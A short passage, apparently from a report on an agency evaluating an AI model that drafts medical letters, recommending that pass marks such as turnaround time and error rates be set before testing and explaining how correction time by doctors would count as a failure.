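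The agency should set its pass marks before the first test, such as usable letters within four hours and no more than two extra serious mistakes per 100 drafts. It should also decide what each kind of failure would mean. If letters arrive on time but doctors need three more minutes to correct each one, the region loses five hours of doctors' time a day. A better-adapted model might fix that, but more chips wouldn't.
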